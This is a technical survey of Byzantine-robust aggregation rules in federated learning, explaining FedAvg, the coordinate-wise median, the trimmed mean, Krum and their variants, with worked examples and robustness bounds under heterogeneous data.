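# Learned and hand-designed aggregation rules against Byzantine clients in federated learning

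## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and the server's choice of aggregation rule

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and never share. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which coordinates the training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the method at Google with phones in mind, because the messages people type and the photos they take are useful for training but too private to collect. Google now uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for personalising Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for rating the credit of small firms, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark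 of attacks and defences.

The server never sees the training data, so it cannot check whether a client trained honestly, or at all. It receives only vectors from the clients, which it combines into one change to the model using an aggregation rule. The choice of rule largely determines how much harm a broken or hostile client can do. Some rules follow a formula that a designer fixed in advance. Others have parameters fitted to data, in the hope that they will separate good contributions from bad ones better than a fixed formula can.

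### One round of training

At the start of each training round, the server picks a set of clients, often at random, and sends them the current global model as a vector $w$ of parameters. Each client trains the model on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It computes the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) on a small batch of examples, moves the parameters a short step the opposite way, and repeats this for one or more passes over its data. The client update, $\Delta_i$ for client $i$, is the model the client ends with minus the model it received. The server applies its aggregation rule to the round's $n$ updates and adds the result to $w$ to get the global model for the next round.

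The standard rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It weights each client by its share $p_i$ of the training examples:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \Delta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = 1.$$

Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In the original algorithm, the clients return whole models and the server averages them, which gives the same result because the weights sum to one.

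If each client computes one exact gradient on all its data, the weighted average of those gradients equals the gradient on the pooled data, so averaging gives the server the same step it would take if it held all the data. With several local steps per round, the two are only approximately equal, but the average of the honest clients' updates, called the honest mean, is still the natural target. A robust rule is designed to approximate it without knowing which clients are honest.

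Much of the work on robustness comes from distributed computing rather than federated learning on phones. In distributed computing, clients are called workers, and each sends a single gradient instead of the result of several passes over local data. In both settings, the server must combine $n$ vectors into one.

### What one Byzantine client can do to an average

A Byzantine client is one that can send the server any vector. The term comes from a parable that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982, about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. Engineers have since used it for failures that follow no pattern. Besides malice, *RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) lists corrupted data and failed communication as causes.

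Researchers plan for an intelligent adversary. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the $f$ Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, see what the honest clients are about to send, and coordinate their replies. But in the usual setting, which *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (2023) spells out, the server is honest and the Byzantine clients cannot forge or block anyone else's messages.

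Against a plain average, one such client is enough. Let the other clients' updates add up to $S$, and suppose the attacker wants the average to equal some vector $U$. It sends $nU - S$, and the server computes

$$\frac{S + (nU - S)}{n} = U.$$

If nine of ten clients send +1 for a single parameter, an attacker controlling the tenth can make the average −5 by sending −59, since (9 − 59)/10 = −5. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates cannot set the average exactly, but can still dominate it by sending a large enough vector in any direction.

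Blanchard and colleagues proved that one Byzantine client can make the weighted sum equal any vector, whatever fixed, non-zero weights the server gives its clients. FedAvg is a special case. They note in the proof that the server could cancel the attack by setting that client's weight to zero if it could identify the client. The result therefore depends on the weights being fixed before the updates arrive. Robust rules, whether hand-designed or learned, avoid this weakness by making each client's influence depend on the updates.

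An obvious defence is to cap the length of every update. Zhang and colleagues include this rule, called norm clipping, among their defences, and it stops the −59. But if the cap is $M$, then $f$ Byzantine clients among $n$ can still add a vector of length up to $fM/n$ to a plain average every round, in any direction they choose. With 20 Byzantine clients in 100, that is up to a fifth of the cap.

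If the server has only the clients' updates, no aggregation rule can protect it against a Byzantine majority. The Byzantine clients can behave like a consistent group of honest clients with different data, and the server cannot tell from the updates which group is honest. Robustness papers therefore commonly assume $f < n/2$, as *ProDiGy* (2025) does. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the server has trustworthy data of its own, and requires only one honest client.

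### Honest clients that look like attackers

When all clients hold data from the same distribution, honest updates differ only by sampling noise, so they lie close together and any update far from them is suspect. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) observes that Byzantine clients can then do harm only by exploiting the noise. Clients can reduce this noise by computing each gradient on more examples.

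Real clients hold heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), data. For example, the photographs on one phone are not a fair sample of everyone's photographs, nor are one hospital's patients a fair sample of all patients. Honest clients' updates therefore differ even without sampling noise. Larger batches reduce the noise but not these differences, because each update accurately reflects a different data distribution.

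Researchers usually create heterogeneity artificially by splitting a standard dataset unevenly among clients. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, divide the clients into ten groups, one for each class of image, and send each training example to its own class's group with probability $q$ and to each of the other nine with probability $(1-q)/9$. At $q = 0.9$, with classes of equal size, about nine in ten of the images held by the "seven" group of a handwritten-digit dataset are sevens. Another common method draws each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. A smaller parameter $\alpha$ makes the mixes more uneven. Zhang and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$. Values of $q$ and $\alpha$ cannot be converted into one another, so "highly heterogeneous" may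 mean different things in different papers.

A client in the "seven" group sends the server an update that pushes the model towards answering "seven", and so does an attacker who has relabelled other digits as sevens. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) describes this confusion between a Byzantine gradient and one from an honest client with outlying data. Robust rules can penalise clients with rare data for being unusual, as *FLARE* (2025) points out, even though the model may need their data most.

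The median can misrepresent the clients even when all of them are honest. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which an odd number of clients alternately hold −1 and +1. With seven clients, four hold −1 and three hold +1, so the mean is −1/7 but the median is −1. The median matches the value held by a bare majority and ignores the other three clients.

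An attacker can widen such a gap without sending anything abnormal. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, all the Byzantine clients copy one honest client. Every vector the server receives matches a genuine update, so the server cannot identify the copies as malicious by inspecting the vectors. The model nevertheless drifts towards the copied client's data. A rule strict enough to exclude attackers who resemble rare honest clients also excludes those clients. The right threshold depends on how the honest data varies, which the server cannot observe directly. This difficulty is much of the reason for fitting a rule to data.

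### The standard attacks and the two measures

Experiments on aggregation rules tend to reuse a few attacks. In sign flipping, a Byzantine client computes an update as usual but sends its negative, often multiplied by some factor, so that the model moves towards higher error. In label flipping, the client trains properly on examples whose labels it has changed, for instance from each digit $l$ to $9 - l$. In a backdoor attack, the client trains on examples that carry a hidden trigger and the attacker's chosen label, so that the finished model behaves normally unless the trigger appears. For example, the model might classify a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) introduced an attack in which Byzantine clients coordinate to shift their updates slightly away from the honest average, while staying within the normal variation of honest updates. The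 shift looks harmless in a single round, but the bias accumulates over many rounds.

Attack names vary between papers. Parsa and colleagues use the name inverse-gradient attack for what others call sign flipping, and some authors call it the omniscient attack. Zhang and colleagues class sign flipping as non-omniscient because the client needs only its own gradient. They use a separate name, inner product manipulation, for the version in which the attacker negates the combined update of the honest clients and so has to see what the others send. Two papers may therefore both report results for sign flipping, but the attacker may have quite different knowledge in each. None of the four attacks has to be tailored to the server's aggregation rule. An adaptive attack, designed against the particular rule in use, is a harder test.

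Researchers use two measures of an attack's outcome. Test accuracy, the share of ordinary test examples that the final model classifies correctly, suits untargeted attacks, which aim to spoil the model as a whole. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with targeted attacks, which damage one task and leave the others alone. For backdoors, the relevant measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer.

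Neither test accuracy nor attack success rate is enough alone. A model with a working backdoor can keep excellent test accuracy, since ordinary test images carry no trigger. Attack success rate can be low simply because training has ruined the model; with ten classes, random guessing picks the attacker's class about one time in ten. Test accuracy also averages over classes, so it can obscure the loss of a single class. On a balanced ten-class test set, a rule that excludes every client holding one of the classes can leave the model unable to recognize that class while lowering its accuracy by at most ten points.

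### Learned or hand-designed, with or without proxy data

Aggregation rules differ in whether they are learned or hand-designed, and in whether the server needs its own data to run them. We call such data proxy data, though individual papers also call it a root dataset, a validation set or a side dataset. Six rules that recur in the literature cover all four combinations of these properties.

| | No proxy data | Proxy data on the server |
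|---|---|---|
| **Hand-designed** | Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, Krum | FLTrust |
| **Learned** | FedLAW (2026) | FedLAW (2023) |

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, and the trimmed mean drops the extreme values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours. FLTrust has the server train on a small clean dataset and weight each client by how closely the direction of its update matches that of the server's update.

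Two different methods are called FedLAW. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks*, fit the clients' weights by gradient descent on proxy data, chiefly to make the global model generalise better. Parsa and colleagues fit them from the gradients and losses that clients report, to resist Byzantine clients. This report calls the two methods FedLAW (2023) and FedLAW (2026), though the later method first appeared as a preprint in November 2025. *Federated Learning with Hypergradient-based Online Update of Aggregation Weights* (2026) calls the 2023 method simply FedLAW.

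Whether FLTrust is learned or hand-designed is open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues classify it as "learning-based", presumably because the server trains a model in every round. Under the definition used here, a learned aggregator must have parameters or weights of its own that are fitted to data before or during federated training. FLTrust therefore counts as hand-designed, because its designers fixed the formula that converts agreement in direction into a weight in advance, and the formula has no fitted parameters.

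Proxy data gives the server a reference point that clients do not control, so the server can avoid assuming that most clients are honest. However, suitable proxy data can be hard to find. McMahan and colleagues argued for federated learning partly because the data available in a data centre is a poor match for what clients hold: Wikipedia does not read like text messages, and Flickr photos are not typical phone photos. *FedLWS* (2025) raises the same difficulty against FedLAW (2023), whose proxy dataset should ideally follow the distribution of the test data. A rule without proxy data avoids this problem but relies entirely on what clients send. In FedLAW (2026) that includes the loss values they report, so a Byzantine client can falsify its loss as well as its update.

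The distinction also affects how to interpret comparisons between rules. If FedLAW (2023) beats the median in an experiment, the reason may be the fitting or the proxy data, which the median doesn't use. Comparing FedLAW (2023) with FLTrust, using the same server data for both, comes closer to testing the effect of the fitting. So does comparing FedLAW (2026) with the median, since neither uses proxy data.

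## Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Krum are the hand-designed rules that most later work builds on or uses as a baseline. All three assume that most clients are honest and send similar updates, so the server can reduce the influence of outliers. The rules become unreliable when honest clients' updates differ widely or when the server misjudges the number of attackers. A learned rule has room to improve on them in these conditions.

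### The formulas

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. Let $\Delta_{(1),k} \le \dots \le \Delta_{(n),k}$ be the clients' $n$ values for parameter $k$, in increasing order. The coordinate-wise median returns the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if $n$ is even. As long as $f < n/2$, the result lies between the smallest and largest honest values, whatever the attackers send. The server doesn't need to know $f$ to compute the median.

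The trimmed mean drops the $b$ smallest and the $b$ largest values and averages the rest:

$$\text{trmean}_b(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n)_k = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{j=b+1}^{n-b}\Delta_{(j),k}.$$

The server has to choose $b$, and the trimmed mean is safe only if $f \le b < n/2$. With $b = 0$ it is the plain average, and with the largest possible $b$ it is the median. The median and the trimmed mean both take little compute, since the server only has to sort $n$ numbers for each of the $d$ parameters.

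Krum compares whole vectors. Blanchard and colleagues first considered a simpler rule, which picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding attackers can defeat it. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a single parameter. One attacker sends −100 and the other sends −15.8, which is the average of all seven values. The average of a set of points always has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks −15.8.

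Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours. For each client $i$, let $N_i$ be the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server computes a score for every client and returns the update with the lowest one:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2, \qquad \text{Krum} = \Delta_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\min_i s(i).$$

An honest client has $n-f-1$ honest peers, enough to fill its neighbour list without any attackers, so distant vectors no longer affect its score. The rule requires $n \ge 2f+3$, which ensures that every neighbour list contains at least one honest update. Its running time is of order $n^2(d + \log n)$ because the server needs the distance between every pair of updates. With 100 clients, the server must compute 4,950 distances between vectors that may have millions of entries.

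Later theoretical work often uses a slightly different version of Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) increases the number of neighbours to $n-f-1$, which extends the rule to any $f < n/2$. A condition quoted for "Krum" may therefore apply to either version.

Krum discards every update but one. Multi-Krum uses more of the honest clients' updates by averaging the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. In the version that Blanchard and colleagues analysed, the server runs Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, until it has $m$ updates. They also mentioned a faster variant, which computes the scores once and takes the best $m$, but left its proof open. Today, "Multi-Krum" usually means this one-pass variant.

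Bulyan adds a second stage to Krum. The server first uses Krum to select a set of updates, then applies a median to each of their parameters (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025, *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*). The second stage addresses a weakness of distances in high dimensions. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, their squared distance is 100. An attacker who shifts one parameter by 5 adds only about 25 to that, so Krum may well accept the update, whereas a median of that parameter would reject the shift. Bulyan also needs a stricter condition on the number of clients, $n \ge 4f+3$.

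*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers corruption that may affect different parameters in different clients, so every client's vector may contain a bad entry. The paper proves that no rule that returns one of its input vectors, including Krum, can be resilient in this setting. The coordinate-wise median is still protected as long as most values of each parameter are uncorrupted.

| Rule | Must know $f$? | Condition | Returns |
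|---|---|---|---|
| Median | No | $f < n/2$ | Middle value of each parameter |
| Trimmed mean | Yes, to set $b$ | $f \le b < n/2$ | Average of the middle $n-2b$ values |
| Krum | Yes | $n \ge 2f+3$ | One client's update |
| Multi-Krum | Yes | As for Krum, with $m \le n-f$ | Average of $m$ clients' updates |
| Bulyan | Yes | $n \ge 4f+3$ | Per-parameter combination of selected updates |

### A worked example with seven clients

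This example uses the same five honest values, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose mean is 1.04, and adds two attackers. This gives $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, the smallest federation in which the original Krum can tolerate two attackers.

In the first case, both attackers send −10, and the plain mean falls to −2.11. In increasing order the values are −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is the fourth, 1.0. The trimmed mean with $b = 2$ drops both attackers and the two largest honest values, and averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 to get 0.967. For Krum, each client has $7-2-2 = 3$ neighbours. A client at 1.0 has the other 1.0 at distance zero, and 0.9 and 1.1 at distance 0.1, so its score is 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The client at 1.1 scores 0.03, the one at 0.9 scores 0.06 and the one at 1.2 scores 0.09. Each attacker has the other at distance zero, but its remaining two neighbours are honest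 clients, so it scores about 240. Krum picks 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

The attackers can move Krum's result without sending anything unusual. If both send 0.9 instead, three clients are at 0.9, and each has two neighbours at distance zero and a third at 0.1, for a score of 0.01. This is lower than the 0.02 of the clients at 1.0, so Krum picks 0.9, the lowest value that any honest client sent.

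| | Both attackers at −10 | Both attackers at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −2.11 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, $b=2$ | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=5$ | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Honest mean (the target) | 1.04 | 1.04 |

In the second column, the plain mean does as well as the median and better than the other three rules. A robust rule limits the damage from false values far from the honest ones, but introduces some error when the false values are close to them. The size of this error depends on the spread of the honest values. Here the honest values are within 0.3 of each other, so an attacker who submits a value in their range can do little harm.

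### What the original proofs guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. They assumed that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution, with mean $g$ and a typical distance of $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ from that mean. The result then holds if

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta^2 = 2h + \frac{2f\,\bigl[(h-2) + f\,(h-1)\bigr]}{h-f-2},$$

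where $h = n-f$ is the number of honest clients.

The difficult case in the proof is when Krum selects an attacker, which requires the attacker's score to be no higher than any honest client's. Each honest client leaves $f+1$ updates out of its neighbour list, and at least one of these must be honest because there are only $f$ attackers. Every neighbour on the list is at least as close as that honest update, so the distances between honest updates limit the honest client's score. They therefore also limit the selected attacker's score and its distance from the honest group.

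The condition is hard to meet. For $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, $\eta$ is about 7.3, so the typical noise in an honest gradient must stay below 14% of the gradient's length. For 100 clients with 20 attackers, $\eta$ is about 36 and the limit falls below 3%. Larger batches reduce the noise in proportion to the square root of their size, but the gradient itself shrinks as training approaches a good model, so the condition eventually fails at any batch size. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their theorem as guaranteeing that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses the same limit on variance relative to the gradient's norm to test whether Krum's guarantee applies.

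For the median and the trimmed mean, the standard results come from Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. They asked how far the trained model ends up from the best possible one when each of $n$ clients holds $N$ examples and a fraction $\alpha = f/n$ of clients is Byzantine. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), and leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the distances are:

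$$\text{median: } \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}} + \frac1N, \qquad \text{trimmed mean: } \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}.$$

Yin et al. (2018) also proved that no algorithm can achieve a better error rate than $\alpha/\sqrt N + 1/\sqrt{nN}$, so the trimmed mean is optimal in this sense. The second term is the sampling error from having $nN$ examples in total. The first is the error the attackers add. If the Byzantine share $\alpha$ stays the same, more data per client reduces this term, but more clients don't.

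The median's extra $1/N$ term arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. With 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples each, the three terms are 0.002, 0.001 and 0.0001, so the $1/N$ term hardly matters. With ten examples each, they are about 0.06, 0.03 and 0.1, and the $1/N$ term is the largest. However, the median's proof needs weaker assumptions. It requires gradients with bounded variance and skewness, whereas the trimmed mean's proof requires sub-exponential gradients, meaning that very large values are exponentially rare. Yin and colleagues also prove versions of these results for losses that are convex but not strongly convex, and for smooth non-convex losses.

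All of this assumes that every client's data comes from the same distribution. It also fits large models badly. The median theorem requires

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(\cdot)}{n-f}} + \frac{0.47\,S}{\sqrt N} < \frac12,$$

where $S$ bounds the skewness and the logarithm grows slowly with the amount of data. For the middle term to stay below one half, there must be more than four times as many honest clients as the model has parameters. The trimmed-mean theorem has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to $d$. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) restates both bounds with the dimension included and notes that neither rule depends on $d$ in the best possible way, though both do well in low dimensions.

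In practice the rules can work far outside these conditions. Yin and colleagues split MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at random among 40 machines and had 5% of them flip their labels. They trained a logistic regression model with close to 8,000 parameters. Its accuracy was 88.0% without attackers. With attackers, it was 76.8% under plain averaging, 87.2% under the median and 86.9% under the trimmed mean. The theorem cannot explain the median's success here, since the model has about 200 times as many parameters as there are machines.

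### The robustness coefficient κ

These early theorems measure different things under different assumptions, which makes the rules hard to compare. *Fixing by Mixing* introduced a common yardstick. An aggregation rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ vectors and any subset $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i - \bar x_S\rVert^2,$$

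where $\bar x_S$ is the mean of the subset. The left side is the squared distance from the honest mean, and the sum on the right measures the honest spread. The inequality has to hold for every subset because any $n-f$ clients might be the honest ones. A smaller $\kappa$ means a more accurate rule.

In the worked example, the honest variance is 0.0104. When the attackers send 0.9, Krum's output is 0.14 away from the honest mean, and its squared error is 1.9 times the variance. Krum's $\kappa$ for seven clients and two attackers is therefore at least 1.9. The same ratio is 0.15 for the median and 0.52 for the trimmed mean, but their $\kappa$ could be higher, because $\kappa$ covers the worst-case inputs and these ratios come from a single set.

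Every rule has $\kappa \ge f/(n-2f)$, so none can reach $\kappa = 0$ when $f > 0$. For example, let $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, with five clients sending 0 and two sending 1. If the five are the honest clients, their variance is zero, so a robust rule has to return 0. But the honest clients might instead be the two that sent 1 and three of those that sent 0, with mean 0.4 and variance 0.24. The squared error is then 0.16, or two-thirds of the variance. The same construction gives the bound for general $n$ and $f$.

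The table gives the upper bounds proved for each rule, evaluated for the seven-client example and for 100 clients with ten attackers. The bounds for the median and the trimmed mean come from *Fixing by Mixing*, with the constants listed in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025). The bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum come from *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026).

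| | Upper bound on $\kappa$ | $n=7$, $f=2$ | $n=100$, $f=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\cdot\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 6.7 | 0.84 |
| Median | $4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 11.1 | 5.1 |
| Krum | $(\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$ | see below | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| Floor for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.67 | 0.125 |

When attackers are few, the trimmed mean has by far the best guarantee of the three rules, because only its bound shrinks towards zero along with $f$. Krum returns a single client's update, which can be far from the average even if every client is honest. The median can also be far from the average when the data are lopsided. In the earlier example of seven honest clients holding −1 and +1, its squared error is 0.75 times the variance even without an attacker.

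The Multi-Krum result is the newest. Practitioners had preferred Multi-Krum to Krum for years because it did better in experiments, but nobody had bounded its $\kappa$. Bareilles and colleagues define $\kappa^\star$ as the smallest $\kappa$ for which the inequality holds, so that each rule has exactly one coefficient, and prove for Multi-Krum that

$$\kappa^\star \le \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(\sqrt2+1)^2,\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt m}+\frac fm\right)^2\right\}.$$

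For small $m$, the first term applies and Multi-Krum has the same bound as Krum. When attackers are a negligible share of the clients, the second term applies once $m$ exceeds about 17% of the number of clients, and the bound then improves as $m$ increases to $n-f$.

They describe this as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. It is the first in terms of $\kappa$, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had proved a guarantee for its adapted Multi-Krum in 2022. The older guarantee bounds the error in terms of the largest distance between any two honest updates, so one outlying honest client can make it very loose.

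The new theorem also does not settle whether Krum or Multi-Krum is better in the worst case. For $n > 3f$, Bareilles and colleagues also prove that Multi-Krum's coefficient with $m = n-f$ is at least $4f/(n-2f)$. Their example places $f$ clients at −1, another $f$ just below +1 and the rest at 0. Multi-Krum discards the clients at −1 because they are slightly farther out, and it fails badly if those clients were honest and the ones near +1 were Byzantine. With 100 clients and ten attackers, the coefficient therefore lies between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum and between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum. The ranges overlap, though Multi-Krum's is lower at both ends. Multi-Krum's upper bound is also loose, since the formula gives 1 with no attackers and $m = n$, even though Multi-Krum is then the plain average and makes no error.

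### Why heterogeneous data weakens the guarantee

Since $\kappa$ multiplies the honest spread, even a good coefficient permits a large error when honest updates differ widely. *Fixing by Mixing* works out the consequence for a whole training run. Suppose that each honest client sends its exact gradient, and that the average squared distance of these gradients from their mean is at most $G^2$. After $T$ rounds, the best model found, $\hat w$, satisfies

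$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal L(\hat w)\rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the honest clients' average loss and $C$ depends on the starting point. More rounds shrink the second term but never the first. If all clients have the same data, $G = 0$ and any finite $\kappa$ is enough. Otherwise attackers can stop training while the gradient is still large. With 100 clients and ten attackers, Krum's coefficient of 6.6 allows a remaining gradient about five times as long as the typical disagreement between honest clients, and the trimmed mean's 0.84 allows one about twice as long. A better rule cannot remove this error altogether, because for any algorithm there are cases in which it is of order $(f/n)\,G^2$.

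*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani et al., 2024) extended the analysis to clients that take $K$ local steps per round. With suitable step sizes, the lasting error is proportional to $\sigma^2/K + G^2$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in a single gradient and $G^2$ measures the heterogeneity across clients. Taking more local steps therefore reduces the error from noise but not from heterogeneity.

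Even with no attacker, heterogeneity can stop training. Suppose three honest clients each have data about a different class and send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which improves the model on all three classes. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because two of the three clients send 0 for each parameter, so the model never changes. Krum would return one of the three updates, which improves the model on only one class.

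Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) measured how severe this problem is in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of colour photographs, with 20 clients, five of which were Byzantine in the runs with attacks. They split the data very unevenly, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, so that clients lacked some classes entirely. They tested both FedSGD, where each client sends one gradient per round, and FedAvg with 50 local steps. The table gives the final test accuracy in per cent; random guessing gets 10.

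| | FedSGD, no attack | FedSGD, label flipping | FedSGD, random noise | FedAvg, no attack | FedAvg, label flipping | FedAvg, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 81.2 | 68.0 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 63.0 | 47.9 | 39.7 |
| Median | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 57.6 | 45.2 | 42.6 |
| Krum | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 27.1 | 27.0 | 21.8 |

Under FedSGD with no attacker and data split unevenly across clients, models trained with the median or Krum learned nothing, while plain averaging reached 81% accuracy. The uneven split caused most of that gap. When Li and colleagues divided the same photographs at random, the median reached 78.8% and Krum 67.5%, against 82.4% for plain averaging. Krum's remaining gap is roughly what one would expect from a rule that discards 19 of 20 updates. The uneven split did less harm on the easier MNIST digits, but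 Krum and the median still scored 18 and 17 percentage points below plain averaging.

In all four MNIST settings, the trimmed mean's accuracy without an attack equals the plain mean's to two decimal places. This would happen if the server set the trim to the true number of attackers, zero, and so trimmed nothing. If so, the trimmed mean's good scores without attackers don't show that trimming tolerates heterogeneous data. With five attackers to trim for, its accuracy under FedSGD fell to 10% in every attack tested, including label flipping, where the plain mean reached 68%.

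The rules did better under FedAvg, which fits the theory that local steps average out noise. With FedAvg, the median and the trimmed mean did protect against random noise, which made the plain mean fail. Against label flipping, they still did slightly worse than no defence. These 2023 results come from one small network and one very uneven data split, so the scores shouldn't be taken as typical, but they show that a server's defence can do more harm than the attack.

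### Misjudging the number of attackers

Every formula above except the median's includes $f$, which a real server doesn't know and has to replace with a guess, $\hat f$. Chen and colleagues worked out how much a wrong guess worsens the result.

Underestimating the number of attackers can badly distort the result. In the seven-client example with two attackers at −10, a trimmed mean set for one attacker removes only one of them, and the remaining values average −1.2 instead of 0.967. If the attackers send −1,000, the result is about −199. Chen and colleagues prove that for any $\hat f$, some rules, including the trimmed mean, have a valid guarantee for up to $\hat f$ attackers and none beyond that. The median doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers and works up to $f < n/2$.

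Guessing too high costs accuracy. A rule built to withstand $\hat f$ attackers must be ready to ignore any $\hat f$ clients, including honest ones with unusual data. If the true number is $f \le \hat f$, its coefficient is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f},$$

and Chen and colleagues show that a combination of Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing, described below, comes within a constant factor of this. The constant is 84, so the formula says more about how the error grows than about its size. With 100 clients and no attackers at all, preparing for ten gives a minimum of 0.11 and preparing for 40 gives 0.67. They prove that the final error of federated training grows in the same proportion.

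The server therefore faces an uneven trade-off in estimating $f$. Underestimating it may remove all protection, whereas overestimating it adds an error limited by how much honest clients differ. This error is small when the clients are similar but may be large when they are very different.

Sampling clients makes it harder to guess how many are Byzantine in a given round, because a small random subset can contain a Byzantine majority by chance. If 20% of a large population is Byzantine and the server samples five clients, attackers form a majority in about 6% of rounds. This is almost certain to happen at least once in 100 rounds, and one such round lets the attackers set the model to anything they like. Allouah and colleagues derive a sample size that makes a Byzantine majority unlikely over a whole training run. By their formula, 99% confidence of an honest majority in all of 1,000 rounds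 requires sampling at least 25 clients per round if 10% of the population is Byzantine, and at least 55 if 20% is.

Federations of a few hospitals or banks can include every client in each round, but a single client is already a large share of the total. The original Krum needs five clients to tolerate one attacker and seven to tolerate two, so it cannot tolerate any in a federation of three or four. The median runs with three clients, but its guarantee is weak at that size. With five clients and one attacker, the floor on $\kappa$ is 0.33, the same as with 100 clients and 20 attackers. Preparing for one more attacker raises the floor to 2 with five clients, but only to 0.36 with 100. The 2026 bounds put Multi-Krum's coefficient for five clients and one attacker between 1.3 and 4.4, so its worst-case squared error exceeds the honest variance. If the server could pick an honest client at random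 and use only that client's update, its average squared error would equal that variance.

### Bucketing, nearest-neighbour mixing and synthetic updates

Three fixes keep the existing aggregation rules but try to make their inputs more alike before the server checks for outliers.

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed alongside their mimic attack, randomly sorts the updates into small groups, averages each group and passes the averages, which vary less than individual updates, to the median, Krum or another rule. For example, a client at −1 and a client at +1 in the same bucket average to 0, a sensible middle value for the median. But one attacker contaminates the average of its whole bucket. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, buckets of two leave 50 averages, of which up to 20 can be bad. Buckets of three leave about 33, so 20 bad averages would be a majority. *Fixing by Mixing*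 argues that bucketing lowers the variance only on average over the random grouping and weakens the worst-case guarantee. In its experiments, bucketing failed against the strongest attacks of the time.

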